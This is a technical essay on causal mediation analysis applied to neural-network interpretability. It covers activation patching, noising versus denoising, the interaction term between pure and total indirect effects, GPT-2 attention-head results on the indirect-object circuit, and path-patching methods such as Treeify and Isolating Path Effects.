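No known gene has all these properties, though the researchers think one could exist. Robins and colleagues construct a similar case from two studies of a treatment for river blindness. They point out that an analyst who randomised both the treatment and the mediator would still find no sign of confounding.

They respond to the problem by changing what the experimenter manipulates. They observe that Pearl's examples of why natural effects matter involve changing the treatment, such as removing a drug's side effect, and leave the mediator alone. In the earlier example of smoking (A), high blood pressure (M) and heart attacks (Y), suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the cigarette has no effect on blood pressure. We can then split smoking into nicotine (N)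 and everything else (O). Ordinary smokers get both, people who quit get neither, and a nicotine-free cigarette sets N to 0 and O to 1.

Under these assumptions, the outcome for someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes is Y(a, M(a')). If nothing unmeasured confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula gives the average of this outcome from existing data on smokers and quitters. The formula is the same as before, but it now makes a prediction that researchers can test in a trial by assigning people to smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, once those exist.

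The counterpart of the recanting witness here is a variable that both parts of the treatment affect directly. Robins and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden variables, data on smokers and quitters identify the effects of the separate parts exactly when no such variable exists. If L is a common cause of M and Y, the formula depends on whether only nicotine or only the other components affect L. A trial with all four combinations of N and O could distinguish between these two theories.

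If both parts affect L, that trial would still measure what nicotine-free cigarettes do. But L would then take a value that it has neither in smokers nor in quitters, so the result would no longer be Y(a, M(a')). The approach therefore replaces the nested counterfactual, which remains unidentified when there is a recanting witness, with a question that a trial can answer. This seems worthwhile for cigarettes, since manufacturers can remove the nicotine. It is less clearly possible for a job-search workshop, where nobody knows how to remove the part that builds confidence and leave the rest.

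### The same conditions in a forward pass

In a network, one matched pair of prompts, such as an indirect-object sentence and its counterfactual version, corresponds to a patient. A forward pass on the same prompt always gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Both runs use the same trained weights, and the first does not affect the second, so together they form a crossover trial of a kind that medicine can rarely carry out.

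The experimenter also knows every function in the model. The table covers each condition behind the mediation formula. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* separately lists a cross-world version of the first condition, which is that Y(a, M(a')) equals Y(a, m) whenever M(a') equals m.

| Condition | In a study of people | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: setting M to a value has the same effect as M taking that value naturally | An assumption. A prescribed aspirin may not act like one the patient chose to take | Holds exactly, because later layers receive only the activation's value |
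| Positivity: the necessary combinations of A and M occur in the data | Some treated people must have the mediator values found among the untreated | The experimenter creates the combination |
| No unmeasured common cause of A and M, or of A and Y | Researchers randomise A, or measure the common causes and adjust for them | The experimenter chooses the prompt |
| No unmeasured common cause of M and Y | Randomising A does not ensure it | Earlier activations affect both, but the experimenter can read them all and set M directly |
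| No common cause of M and Y that A affects | Often doubtful, as with heart rhythm during CPR | False for almost any component, but the nested counterfactual is still computable |
| Cross-world independence | Untestable without a crossover trial | Usually false across a set of prompts, and unnecessary |

Cross-world independence usually fails in a network because the two prompts in a pair have much in common. The names and the template influence both the head's activation on the counterfactual prompt and how the rest of the model responds to the clean one. The mediation formula would then give the wrong average, but the experimenter doesn't need it, since she can compute Y(a, M(a')) for each pair and average the results.

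She can, however, get the formula's answer by accident if she runs each clean prompt with an activation taken from the counterfactual prompt of another, randomly chosen pair. This shuffling breaks the link between M(a') and Y(a, m), and on average gives exactly the product in the second line of the derivation. In the aspirin example, where the habitual aspirin takers were the ones who needed it, matched replacements give a recovery rate of 1 and shuffled ones a rate of 1/2. Both quantities are legitimate, but only the matched one is the average natural counterfactual.

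### Is the residual stream a recanting witness?

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) connect the theorem to transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They argue that a transformer always contains a recanting witness, because the residual stream "guarantees this condition for every mediator by construction". They therefore suspect that activation patching may not isolate what a single component contributes.

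Let R be the residual stream where a head reads it, V the head's output and Y the logit difference. The edges are then A → R, R → V, V → Y and, for the bypass, R → Y, as in Avin and colleagues' counterexample. To isolate the path through the head, the stream must take its value from the clean prompt when the head reads it and from the counterfactual prompt everywhere else, which makes it a recanting witness for the paths through the head.

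A researcher who has a network's weights can still determine the effect. The theorem is about an investigator who knows the graph and the results of every experiment but not the functions. Many models fit what she knows, and they disagree about the effect. The weights specify the functions, which leaves only one model. If the three values of U were three pairs of prompts, the researcher could run the third pair on both inputs and read off R. R would be 1 under a' and 0 under a in the first model, and 0 under both in the second, so she could tell the two models apart.

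Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same kind of calculation in the proof of their first proposition. They write the stream after a component as the sum of the component's output and everything that bypasses it. They then add the component's output from the clean prompt to the bypass from the counterfactual prompt, and run the later layers on the result. They prove that the resulting change in the model's output equals the path-specific effect with the bypass edges blocked. This takes one patched forward pass once the experimenter has stored the component's clean output. The paper's own proof therefore shows that the recanting witness does not prevent researchers from computing this effect in a transformer.

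A recanting witness is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a nonzero interaction term. In the earlier model with M = A and Y = A + M + 2AM, the interaction term is 2, but no variable is a recanting witness because only the input itself has both an open and a blocked path to Y. Conversely, if R = A, V = R and Y = R + V, then R is a witness for the path through V, but the interaction term is 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a more general version of this second point, that the interaction is 0 whenever the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range of activations, even though the residual stream still bypasses the component.

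Their main result, that the total and pure indirect effects differ by an interaction term, doesn't depend on the appeal to recanting witnesses. Knowing the functions completely removes the identification problem that recanting witnesses cause, but the interaction remains because it is a property of those functions. In practice, a recanting witness in a network may need two values in the same calculation, which path patching provides by intervening on edges.

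### What full access does not settle

A researcher who can compute every nested counterfactual still has to decide which one she wants. Suppose L = A, M = A + L and Y = L + M, again with a = 1 and a' = 0. Inserting M's clean value into the counterfactual run raises Y by 2. Opening only A → M → Y raises it by 1, because M is then computed with L = 0. The model has no interaction and both numbers are exact, but they measure different effects, and "the effect of M" could mean either. An exact value for an effect also does not establish which algorithm the network uses, which is a separate identification problem.

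She also has to choose the prompts. In Avin and colleagues' first model, the path through V has an average effect of 1/2 when U = 1 and no effect otherwise. If U's three values are equally common, the overall average is 1/6. A dataset containing only prompt pairs that correspond to U = 1 would give 1/2, and a dataset with none of them would give 0, even though the network is the same. In the theory of mediation the population is given, but in circuit research someone determines it by writing the prompt templates. If the prompts are a sample from a larger set, the average also has ordinary sampling error, which access to the weights does not remove.

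When the output or a mediator is sampled text, the network supplies probabilities and a sampler uses random numbers to pick the tokens. With a single sampled mediator, cross-world independence holds by construction for each prompt pair if the sampler uses separate random numbers for the mediator and the answer. The mediation formula then gives the right average.

The difficulty returns when a sampled passage is a recanting witness. Suppose a model writes a first line (R), then a second line based on it (V), and then an answer (Y) that draws on both. The weights determine how likely each first line is under each prompt, but not which first line under a corresponds to which first line under a'. The two models in the counterexample have the same probabilities but match the lines differently.

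One natural choice is to use the same random number for both prompts and set R = 1 whenever that number falls below the prompt's probability that R = 1. This reproduces the second model, so the effect along A → R → V → Y is 0. With independent draws, both values of R are 0 with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the probability that Y = 1 is 8/9 and the effect is 1/18. The matching in the first model gives an effect of 1/6. All three effects are compatible with the same weights and prompts.

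When the same nested value appears twice in one counterfactual, as L(a') does in Y(a', L(a'), M(a, L(a'))), Wu and colleagues insist that both appearances refer to the same realised value and not to two independent draws. For sampled text, this means generating the passage once and supplying it to both later steps. The rule doesn't cover how to match a passage written under a with one written under a', so anyone making a path-specific claim that needs both passages has to specify how the sampler pairs them.

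## What activation patching measures

In a network, each of the nested counterfactuals Y(a, M(a')) and Y(a', M(a)) takes one patched run to compute. Comparing that run with an unpatched run on the same prompt gives one of the two indirect effects. The two effects can differ a great deal.

### From gender bias to patching

Mueller and colleagues date the wider popularity of causal methods in interpretability to 2020, when *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a sentence and a prediction. The paper's simplest prompt is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, Vig and colleagues keep the word "nurse" but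 set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

These are the pure effects Pearl defined, as long as *a* stands for the edited sentence, as it does in Vig and colleagues' setup. A researcher who treats the original, stereotyped sentence as the clean prompt would call the same forward pass noising.

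The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The edit changed "she" to "he". When each head's attention weights from that last word were patched, a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144.

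They also found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. Any gap between the sum and the total is the interaction term, INT, so INT was small. They checked this by computing the pure and total indirect effects for every head on every sentence in the dataset. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two effects agreed on average. The fit left about a fifth of the variation unexplained (R² was 0.78), so the agreement was looser for individual heads on individual sentences.

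If the two effects always agreed this well, it would hardly matter which way researchers patched.

### Noising and denoising as estimands

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising, and warn that they are not mirror images of each other. In noising, one runs the clean prompt, inserts the component's counterfactual value and observes what breaks. In denoising, one runs the counterfactual prompt, inserts the clean value and observes what recovers. In the notation of mediation analysis:

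- noising gives Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), the total indirect effect;
- denoising gives Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the pure indirect effect;
- noising minus denoising gives INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this correspondence for any single head or MLP in a transformer. For each prompt pair in GPT-2 small, noising each head separately takes 146 forward passes, one on each prompt and one patched run per head. Adding the denoising runs brings the total to 290, and INT can then be computed by subtraction without further passes.

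The terminology is less consistent than the formulas. In another example, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) ask a model two arithmetic questions, insert an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the probabilities shift towards the first question's answer.

| Source | Name used | What it compares | Name used here |
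|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Natural indirect effect | Reference run, with and without the treated mediator | Pure |
| Vig and colleagues | Natural indirect effect | Original sentence, with and without the mediator value from the edited one | Pure, if the edited sentence is a |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Indirect effect | One question, with and without an activation from the other | Pure, if the question supplying the activation is a |
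| Mueller and colleagues | Indirect effect | Normal run, with and without a replaced mediator | Total, if the normal run uses the clean prompt |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Natural indirect effect | Clean run, with and without the counterfactual mediator | Total |

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use an example with two components, A and B, that feed a third to show why the direction of patching matters. A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. If we patch A, B belongs to the bypass and keeps its value from the run we are patching. The table also includes a plain sum for comparison.

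| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noising A, Y(a, M(a')) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising A, Y(a', M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, Y(a') | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total indirect effect** | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Pure indirect effect** | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **INT** | | | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the output requires both A and B (AND), removing A from a clean run destroys the output, but restoring A to a counterfactual run has no effect because B is still missing, so only noising finds A. If either component is enough (OR), removing A from a clean run has no effect because B is still there, but restoring A alone brings the output back, so only denoising finds A. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether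 it is sufficient to restore it. Both results depend on the state of the rest of the model.

The result also depends on a component's place in the network. In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when both words are present there. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its stored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". INT is therefore 1 for the head and 0 for the neuron, although both belong to the same AND circuit. A late component's large pure effect can depend heavily on what earlier components computed.

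In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the plain sum an ADDER gate and use the asymmetry to sort a circuit's edges. They ran a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising, then classed the edges found only with noising as AND edges, those found only with denoising as OR edges, and the rest as ADDER edges. They then deleted one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Deleting one AND edge did about as much damage as deleting two. Deleting a single OR edge did little damage, and deleting two ADDER edges did considerably more than deleting one. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) relies on the same asymmetry and also combines noising and denoising.

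Labeling edges is less precise than measuring their INT. An edge with a pure effect of 1 and a total effect of 3 would pass a threshold of 0.5 in both searches and count as an ADDER edge, even though its INT is 2. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps, so Chen and colleagues match the sizes of the two circuits before comparing them.

### Interaction as curvature

Real components are not logic gates, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a more general account of where INT comes from. A component adds its output to the residual stream, and so does its bypass. Let z be the stream just after this addition, and let Ψ(z) be the output that the later layers compute from it, for example the logit difference. Let z' be the stream's value on the counterfactual prompt. Changing the prompt from a' to a changes the component's output by ΔM and the bypass's contribution by ΔB. The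 four runs then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram:

- Y(a') = Ψ(z')
- Y(a', M(a)) = Ψ(z' + ΔM)
- Y(a, M(a')) = Ψ(z' + ΔB)
- Y(a) = Ψ(z' + ΔM + ΔB)

Denoising and noising both move the stream by ΔM. Denoising does so along the side of the parallelogram where the bypass has its counterfactual value, and noising along the opposite side, where the bypass has its clean value. INT is the difference between the resulting changes in Ψ. If Ψ has the same slope in the direction ΔM on both sides, the changes are equal. If the slope changes as the bypass moves by ΔB, they can differ, and the rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative. Integrating along both directions gives

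INT = ΔMᵀ H̄ ΔB,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. INT is thus the average curvature of the later computation, taken along the component's change in one direction and the bypass's change in the other. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖ΔM‖ × ‖ΔB‖ × K,

where K is the largest curvature of Ψ, in any direction, at any point of the parallelogram.

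In the simplest case, the stream is a single number, Ψ(z) = z², z' = 0 and both changes equal 1. The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the pure effect is 1, the total effect is 3 and INT is 2. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so multiplying it by the two changes also gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. In the earlier model Y = A + M², the square produced no interaction because only M passed through it. In a transformer, the component and its bypass are already summed when the next layer reads the stream, so the same nonlinearity can act on both.

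INT is zero if either the component or the bypass doesn't change between the two prompts. It is also zero if the effects of moving the two add up, as they do whenever Ψ is affine on the parallelogram. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since positive curvature in one region can cancel negative curvature in another. The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, which holds for the operations in GPT-2. The conditions for INT to be zero use only the four corner values, so they also hold for networks with kinks.

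Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the formula on six heads of the indirect-object circuit by gradually moving each head's patched activation from its clean value to its counterfactual value. The magnitude of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as it should if ΔB stays fixed and the average curvature doesn't change much over that range.

The bound may also explain why the two effects agreed for Vig and colleagues. Halving both ΔM and ΔB cuts the bound to a quarter but the effects only by about half, so INT should be small relative to the effects when the prompts are sufficiently similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the edit in the attention experiments swapped a single pronoun. That pronoun is also the last word of the prompt, and GPT-2 attends only backwards, so activations at the earlier words are identical in the two runs and the change is confined to one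 position. The edit also had a modest effect on the output. In GPT-2 small it raised the probability ratio by about 25 percent on average, whereas the edits to professions, such as "nurse" to "man", raised it more than a hundredfold.

### How far the rankings diverge

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked whether the two effects give the same ranking. They computed both effects for every attention head, averaged them over prompt pairs, and took the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match exactly. They used exact patching rather than the faster gradient estimates. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The results for GPT-2 small are below.

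| Task | How the counterfactual differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | The two names trade places throughout | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The prompts come from Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (complete "from the year 1517 to the year 15") | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
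| Indirect object, pABC | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task with pABC prompts in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

These low correlations may overstate the disagreement about the heads that matter. A Spearman correlation gives every head the same weight, and most heads have effects close to zero, where tiny differences determine their rank. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so they have more of these heads than GPT-2 small. The stronger evidence of serious disagreement comes from individual heads in GPT-2 small, several of which have large effects when patched in one direction and almost none in the other.

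Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern across tasks to how similar the prompts are. Similar wording can't fully explain it, since the greater-than prompts differ from their counterfactuals only in the last two digits of a year. Symmetry is another possible explanation. Swapping the names in an indirect-object sentence produces another sentence of the same kind, with the right and wrong answers exchanged. If we treat the swapped sentence as the clean prompt, the same four forward passes give the same INT with the opposite sign, because the logit difference now subtracts the names in the other order. The average INT is therefore exactly zero in a dataset that includes every pair in both directions, however large INT is for each pair, and close to zero in a dataset with randomly drawn names. The same would be true of subject–verb agreement if edits from singular to plural and from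 plural to singular are equally common. The pABC and greater-than pairs lack this symmetry.

A ranking of averages can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison by Vig and colleagues is better evidence for the role of similarity because it used individual heads on individual sentences, so no effects cancelled out in averaging.

Compiled models give different results. Tracr compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can use the compiled model to evaluate circuit-discovery methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed INT for 129 Tracr programs from a public benchmark. In 99 of them, its magnitude was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

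The reason is that Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can arise only where an operation combines the patched variable with something else that also differs between the two inputs, as when a program compares two counts. In most of these programs, noising and denoising would give the same answer, so a good score there is little evidence about models in which they give different answers.

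### Three patterns among GPT-2's heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to the indirect-object circuit, whose heads Wang and colleagues had already sorted by function. They used 1,000 sentences, each paired with a pABC sentence built from the same template. This differs slightly from the method of Wang and colleagues, who replaced activations with averages over many pABC sentences. No single prompt produces such an average, so the average doesn't define a pure effect or an INT. The table gives some of the results in units of logit difference. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

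| Head | Group | Pure effect | INT | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
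| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| L11H10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 |

**Backup compensation.** All three Name Movers (the main name-copying heads) and five of the eight Backup heads have a negative INT. Inserting L9H9's clean output into a pABC run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Removing the same output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294, which ranks the head twelfth. L9H6 has the second-largest pure effect, but noising it improves the model's performance, so it drops to 142nd of 144. Ranking heads by noising alone would therefore make L9H6, a Name Mover, look like one of the most harmful heads in the model.

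**Context-specific mechanisms.** The Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads have a pure effect near zero and a positive INT. The four S-Inhibition heads are similar, with pure effects between −0.02 and 0.25. The prompts make this almost inevitable. These heads steer the Name Movers' attention, but a pABC run contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy, however well the restored signal directs them. The mechanism is an AND gate that needs both the signal about the names and the names themselves. L9H9's clean output, by contrast, already carries "Mary", so restoring it has an effect even in the pABC run.

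The two Negative Name Movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction (INT), so they do less harm when the rest of the model is in its clean state. This is weak evidence of a pattern among harmful mechanisms, because there are only two such heads and the interaction for one of them is just 0.021.

Neither ranking recovers the published circuit. The top 26 heads by total effect include all nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads, but not L9H6. L9H6 ranks second by pure effect, but L5H5, in 19th place, is the only one of the nine still in the top 26.

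### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against removing INT and ranking components by the pure effect alone. They think researchers should report INT as a diagnostic, because it can indicate when conclusions depend on the prompts and when a ranking by noising will miss part of a mechanism. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can carry clinical and biological information. Mutlu, Ikram and Ikram (2019) made a similar case for negative interactions, citing drug treatment and enzyme regulation as processes that may produce them.

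Another reason not to call INT an error is that which effect counts as pure depends on which prompt one labels "clean", whereas for a fixed output measure swapping the labels leaves INT unchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write as though the pure effect were the component's real contribution and noising distorted it, but the two effects measure different things. Someone who plans to disable a head in a working model needs to know the total effect, which is 0.294 for L9H9 on these sentences.

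INT is a less reliable guide to what a component does, partly because it depends on the scale of the output, as VanderWeele also pointed out in 2009. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and its bypass independently adds another 2. In logits, INT is zero. If the counterfactual run starts at a logit difference of 0 and we consider only the two names, the probability of the correct name rises from 50 percent to 88 with either contribution alone and to 98 with both. INT is then −28 percentage points, and the head looks like half of an OR gate. If the run starts at −4, the probabilities are 2, 12 and 50 percent, INT is +28 points, and the same head looks like half of an AND gate.

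The choice of scale also affects a finding by Vig and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the neurons sum to 4.0, but patching all of them together gives 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. But they measured effects with a ratio of probabilities, and independent contributions to a ratio multiply. For a single input sentence, many small effects that sum to 4.0 could compound to as much as e⁴ − 1, or about 54, without any interaction on a logarithmic scale, so some of the apparent amplification may come from the measure.

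Averages can also mislead. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than its mean. INT also varies widely for some heads. L10H7's INT averages 0.365, but its reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 across pairs. With name-swapped prompts, the average may be close to zero only because opposite values cancel. Researchers who report INT should therefore show its spread, especially if they use it as a sign of dependence on the prompt.

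The sign of INT doesn't identify a mechanism either. L9H9's negative value shows that the head adds less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, possibly because other heads supply the same information or because later heads counteract it. Among the Backup heads, knocking out the Name Movers hardly changes the effect of L10H10, which has a clearly negative INT, but increases the effect of L10H2 sixfold, even though its INT is only −0.074. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they could interpret the patterns because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the groups by other means. Nobody has yet shown that the same patterns would reveal the roles of heads in an unmapped circuit.

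Even when a component's INT is small, its effect can depend on the state of other components. L11H2, another Backup head, has an INT of 0.002, so noising and denoising give almost the same result: the head lowers the logit difference by 0.36. But after the three Name Movers are knocked out, it raises the logit difference by 0.24. INT compares only two states of the rest of the model, one entirely clean and one entirely counterfactual, and a partial knockout is neither. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring INT is "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search", though they hope it can narrow down which combinations to try.

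## Path patching along edges and whole paths

Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Circuit claims are usually about specific connections, for example that the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers, which then write the answer. To test such a connection, an experimenter has to change what one component receives from another without changing the sender's other effects.

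### Node, edge and path interventions

In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) order interventions by how selective they are. A node intervention sets a variable for everything that depends on it. An edge intervention sets it for only one dependent variable, so A can pass the value a to M and a' to Y. A path intervention sets it for only one directed path, so two paths can carry different values even if they begin with the same edge.

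| Intervention | What the experimenter sets | Operation in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A component's output, for all its readers | Activation patching |
| Edge | What one reader receives from one sender | Edge patching |
| Path | The prompt, for one route to the logits | Path patching with copied nodes |

Edge patching is simple in a transformer because each component reads a sum. The experimenter subtracts the sender's output from the reader's input and adds the replacement.

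Every node intervention is an edge intervention that sends the same value along all edges leaving the node. Similarly, every edge intervention is a path intervention that gives the same value to all paths beginning with that edge. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that, in Pearl's model with independent random terms, one can identify the result of a path intervention from data exactly when the intervention reduces to an edge intervention. A recanting witness prevents this reduction, but in a network the experimenter can still compute the result.

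### An edge belongs to many paths

Consider a network with three components, P, Q and R, in successive layers. Each one copies whatever it reads from the residual stream, and Y is the stream's final value:

P = x, Q = x + P, R = x + P + Q, Y = x + P + Q + R.

Let x be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Then Y is 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The signal can pass through or go around each of the three components, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and each path contributes 1.

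When the edge P → Q is patched, Q receives 0 from P while R and Y still receive 1. Q falls from 2 to 1, R from 4 to 3 and Y from 8 to 6. The edge's score is 2 because it lies on two paths, x → P → Q → Y and x → P → Q → R → Y. Patching P itself lowers Y by 4, since four paths run through it. The scores of all ten edges add up to 20, although the total effect is 8, because each path counts once for every edge on it. An edge's score alone doesn't distinguish an edge on a single strong path from an edge on many weak ones.

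The original version of path patching has the same property. To measure how a head h influences a set of receivers, Wang and colleagues run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then run the clean prompt with h patched and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and record what the receivers compute. In a fourth pass, they insert those recorded values into a clean run and measure the logit difference. Freezing the other heads blocks every route from h to a receiver that passes through another head, but the MLPs recompute, so the "path" from h to a receiver includes all the routes through the MLPs between them. The change then spreads from the receiver to the logits along every available route.

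### Giving each path its own copy

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. Its example has two components, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection around it. The stream after the first component is A(x) = f₀(x) + x, and the output is G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x). A researcher who suspects that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ writes can test this with path patching.

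1. State which paths matter. Here the claim is that all of them do except x → f₀ → f₁ → output.
2. Copy every node that has more than one reader, along with everything upstream of it, until each copy has a single reader. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this operation "Treeify". The input now appears once for each path: f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.
3. Give the clean prompt to the copies on important paths and the counterfactual prompt to the rest, in this case only x₃.
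4. Compare the result with an ordinary run on the clean prompt. If the claim is right, the two outputs agree.

For example, let f₀(x) = x and f₁(u) = u², with a clean input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. The ordinary run gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Setting x₃ to 0 gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the path matters and the researcher should reject the claim.

All unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues justify this with an example in which three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. Giving the three components different prompts could produce an average that no single prompt would normally produce, which could disturb the rest of the network. Sharing one prompt also lets the software compute repeated expressions once rather than once per copy.

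For a single unimportant node, they say the method measures the natural indirect effect through that node when the input changes from the reference to the counterfactual. Since the reference input here is the clean prompt, this is the total indirect effect, and the method is a form of noising. For paths, it measures the path-specific effect of those the researcher has dismissed. In the example, the route through f₀ and f₁ has an effect of 3 when everything else is clean. Denoising that route alone would give f₁(1 + 0) = 1.

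They average the absolute output difference over a dataset so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel. They then divide this average by the average difference when every path receives the counterfactual prompt, and subtract the ratio from 1 to get the "proportion explained".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried path patching on induction, in which a model continues a sequence the way it continued earlier. For instance, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the usual account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" uses the marks to find what followed the previous "N". The researchers tested this account on 100,000 passages of web text, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. A score of 0 percent meant that an explanation did no better than assuming both induction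 heads were irrelevant.

| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Only the paths in the usual account | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens by way of other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also the preceding tokens, to match longer sequences | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one induction head repeat earlier tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The first row is a substantial correction to a well-known explanation. The later gains are harder to judge because a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100 percent by definition. Each addition had a reason, though. The last one came from inspecting individual tokens, which showed that one of the two heads favoured names that had appeared before, whether or not the preceding word matched.

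A high score also doesn't mean that the list of paths is complete. If the output depends on the majority of many identical components, any set of paths that includes a majority of them gets a full score, even if it leaves out the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say their score measures sufficiency.

### Sixteen million paths

Path patching tests a set of paths that someone has already proposed. Finding the paths is harder because there are so many. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer, and a signal can go through or around each of the 24 sublayers. At a single token position, this gives 2²⁴ (16,777,216) paths, although the graph has only 325 edges. If the 12 heads in each layer are separate nodes, a path has 13 choices at each attention sublayer and 2 at each MLP, which gives 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion. Anyone searching for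 whole paths can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score one path at a time and avoid copying the network. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, starts from a clean run with all its activations stored. It passes a change along the path, computing at each component

change out = f(clean input + change in) − f(clean input).

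The next component on the path receives this change, and every other component keeps its clean input. At the end, the method adds the last change to the final residual stream and recomputes the prediction.

On the path x → f₀ → f₁ from the earlier example, the input changes by −1. The output of f₀ then changes by 0 − 1 = −1. Since the input to f₁ is normally 2, its output changes by (2 − 1)² − 2² = −3. The final output falls from 6 to 3, the same result as with copied nodes. This is a total effect, because the rest of the network stays clean. The initial change can come from a counterfactual prompt or from removing the embedding's contribution along the path.

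The search chooses paths by working backwards from the logits. It extends a partial path only if replacing everything that enters at its upstream end has an effect above a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that no completed path matters more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when completions cancel each other out. If f₀(x) were −x, for example, the input to f₁ would always be x − x = 0. The partial path from f₁ to the logits would then score zero, and the search would drop both routes into f₁, although each has an effect by itself.

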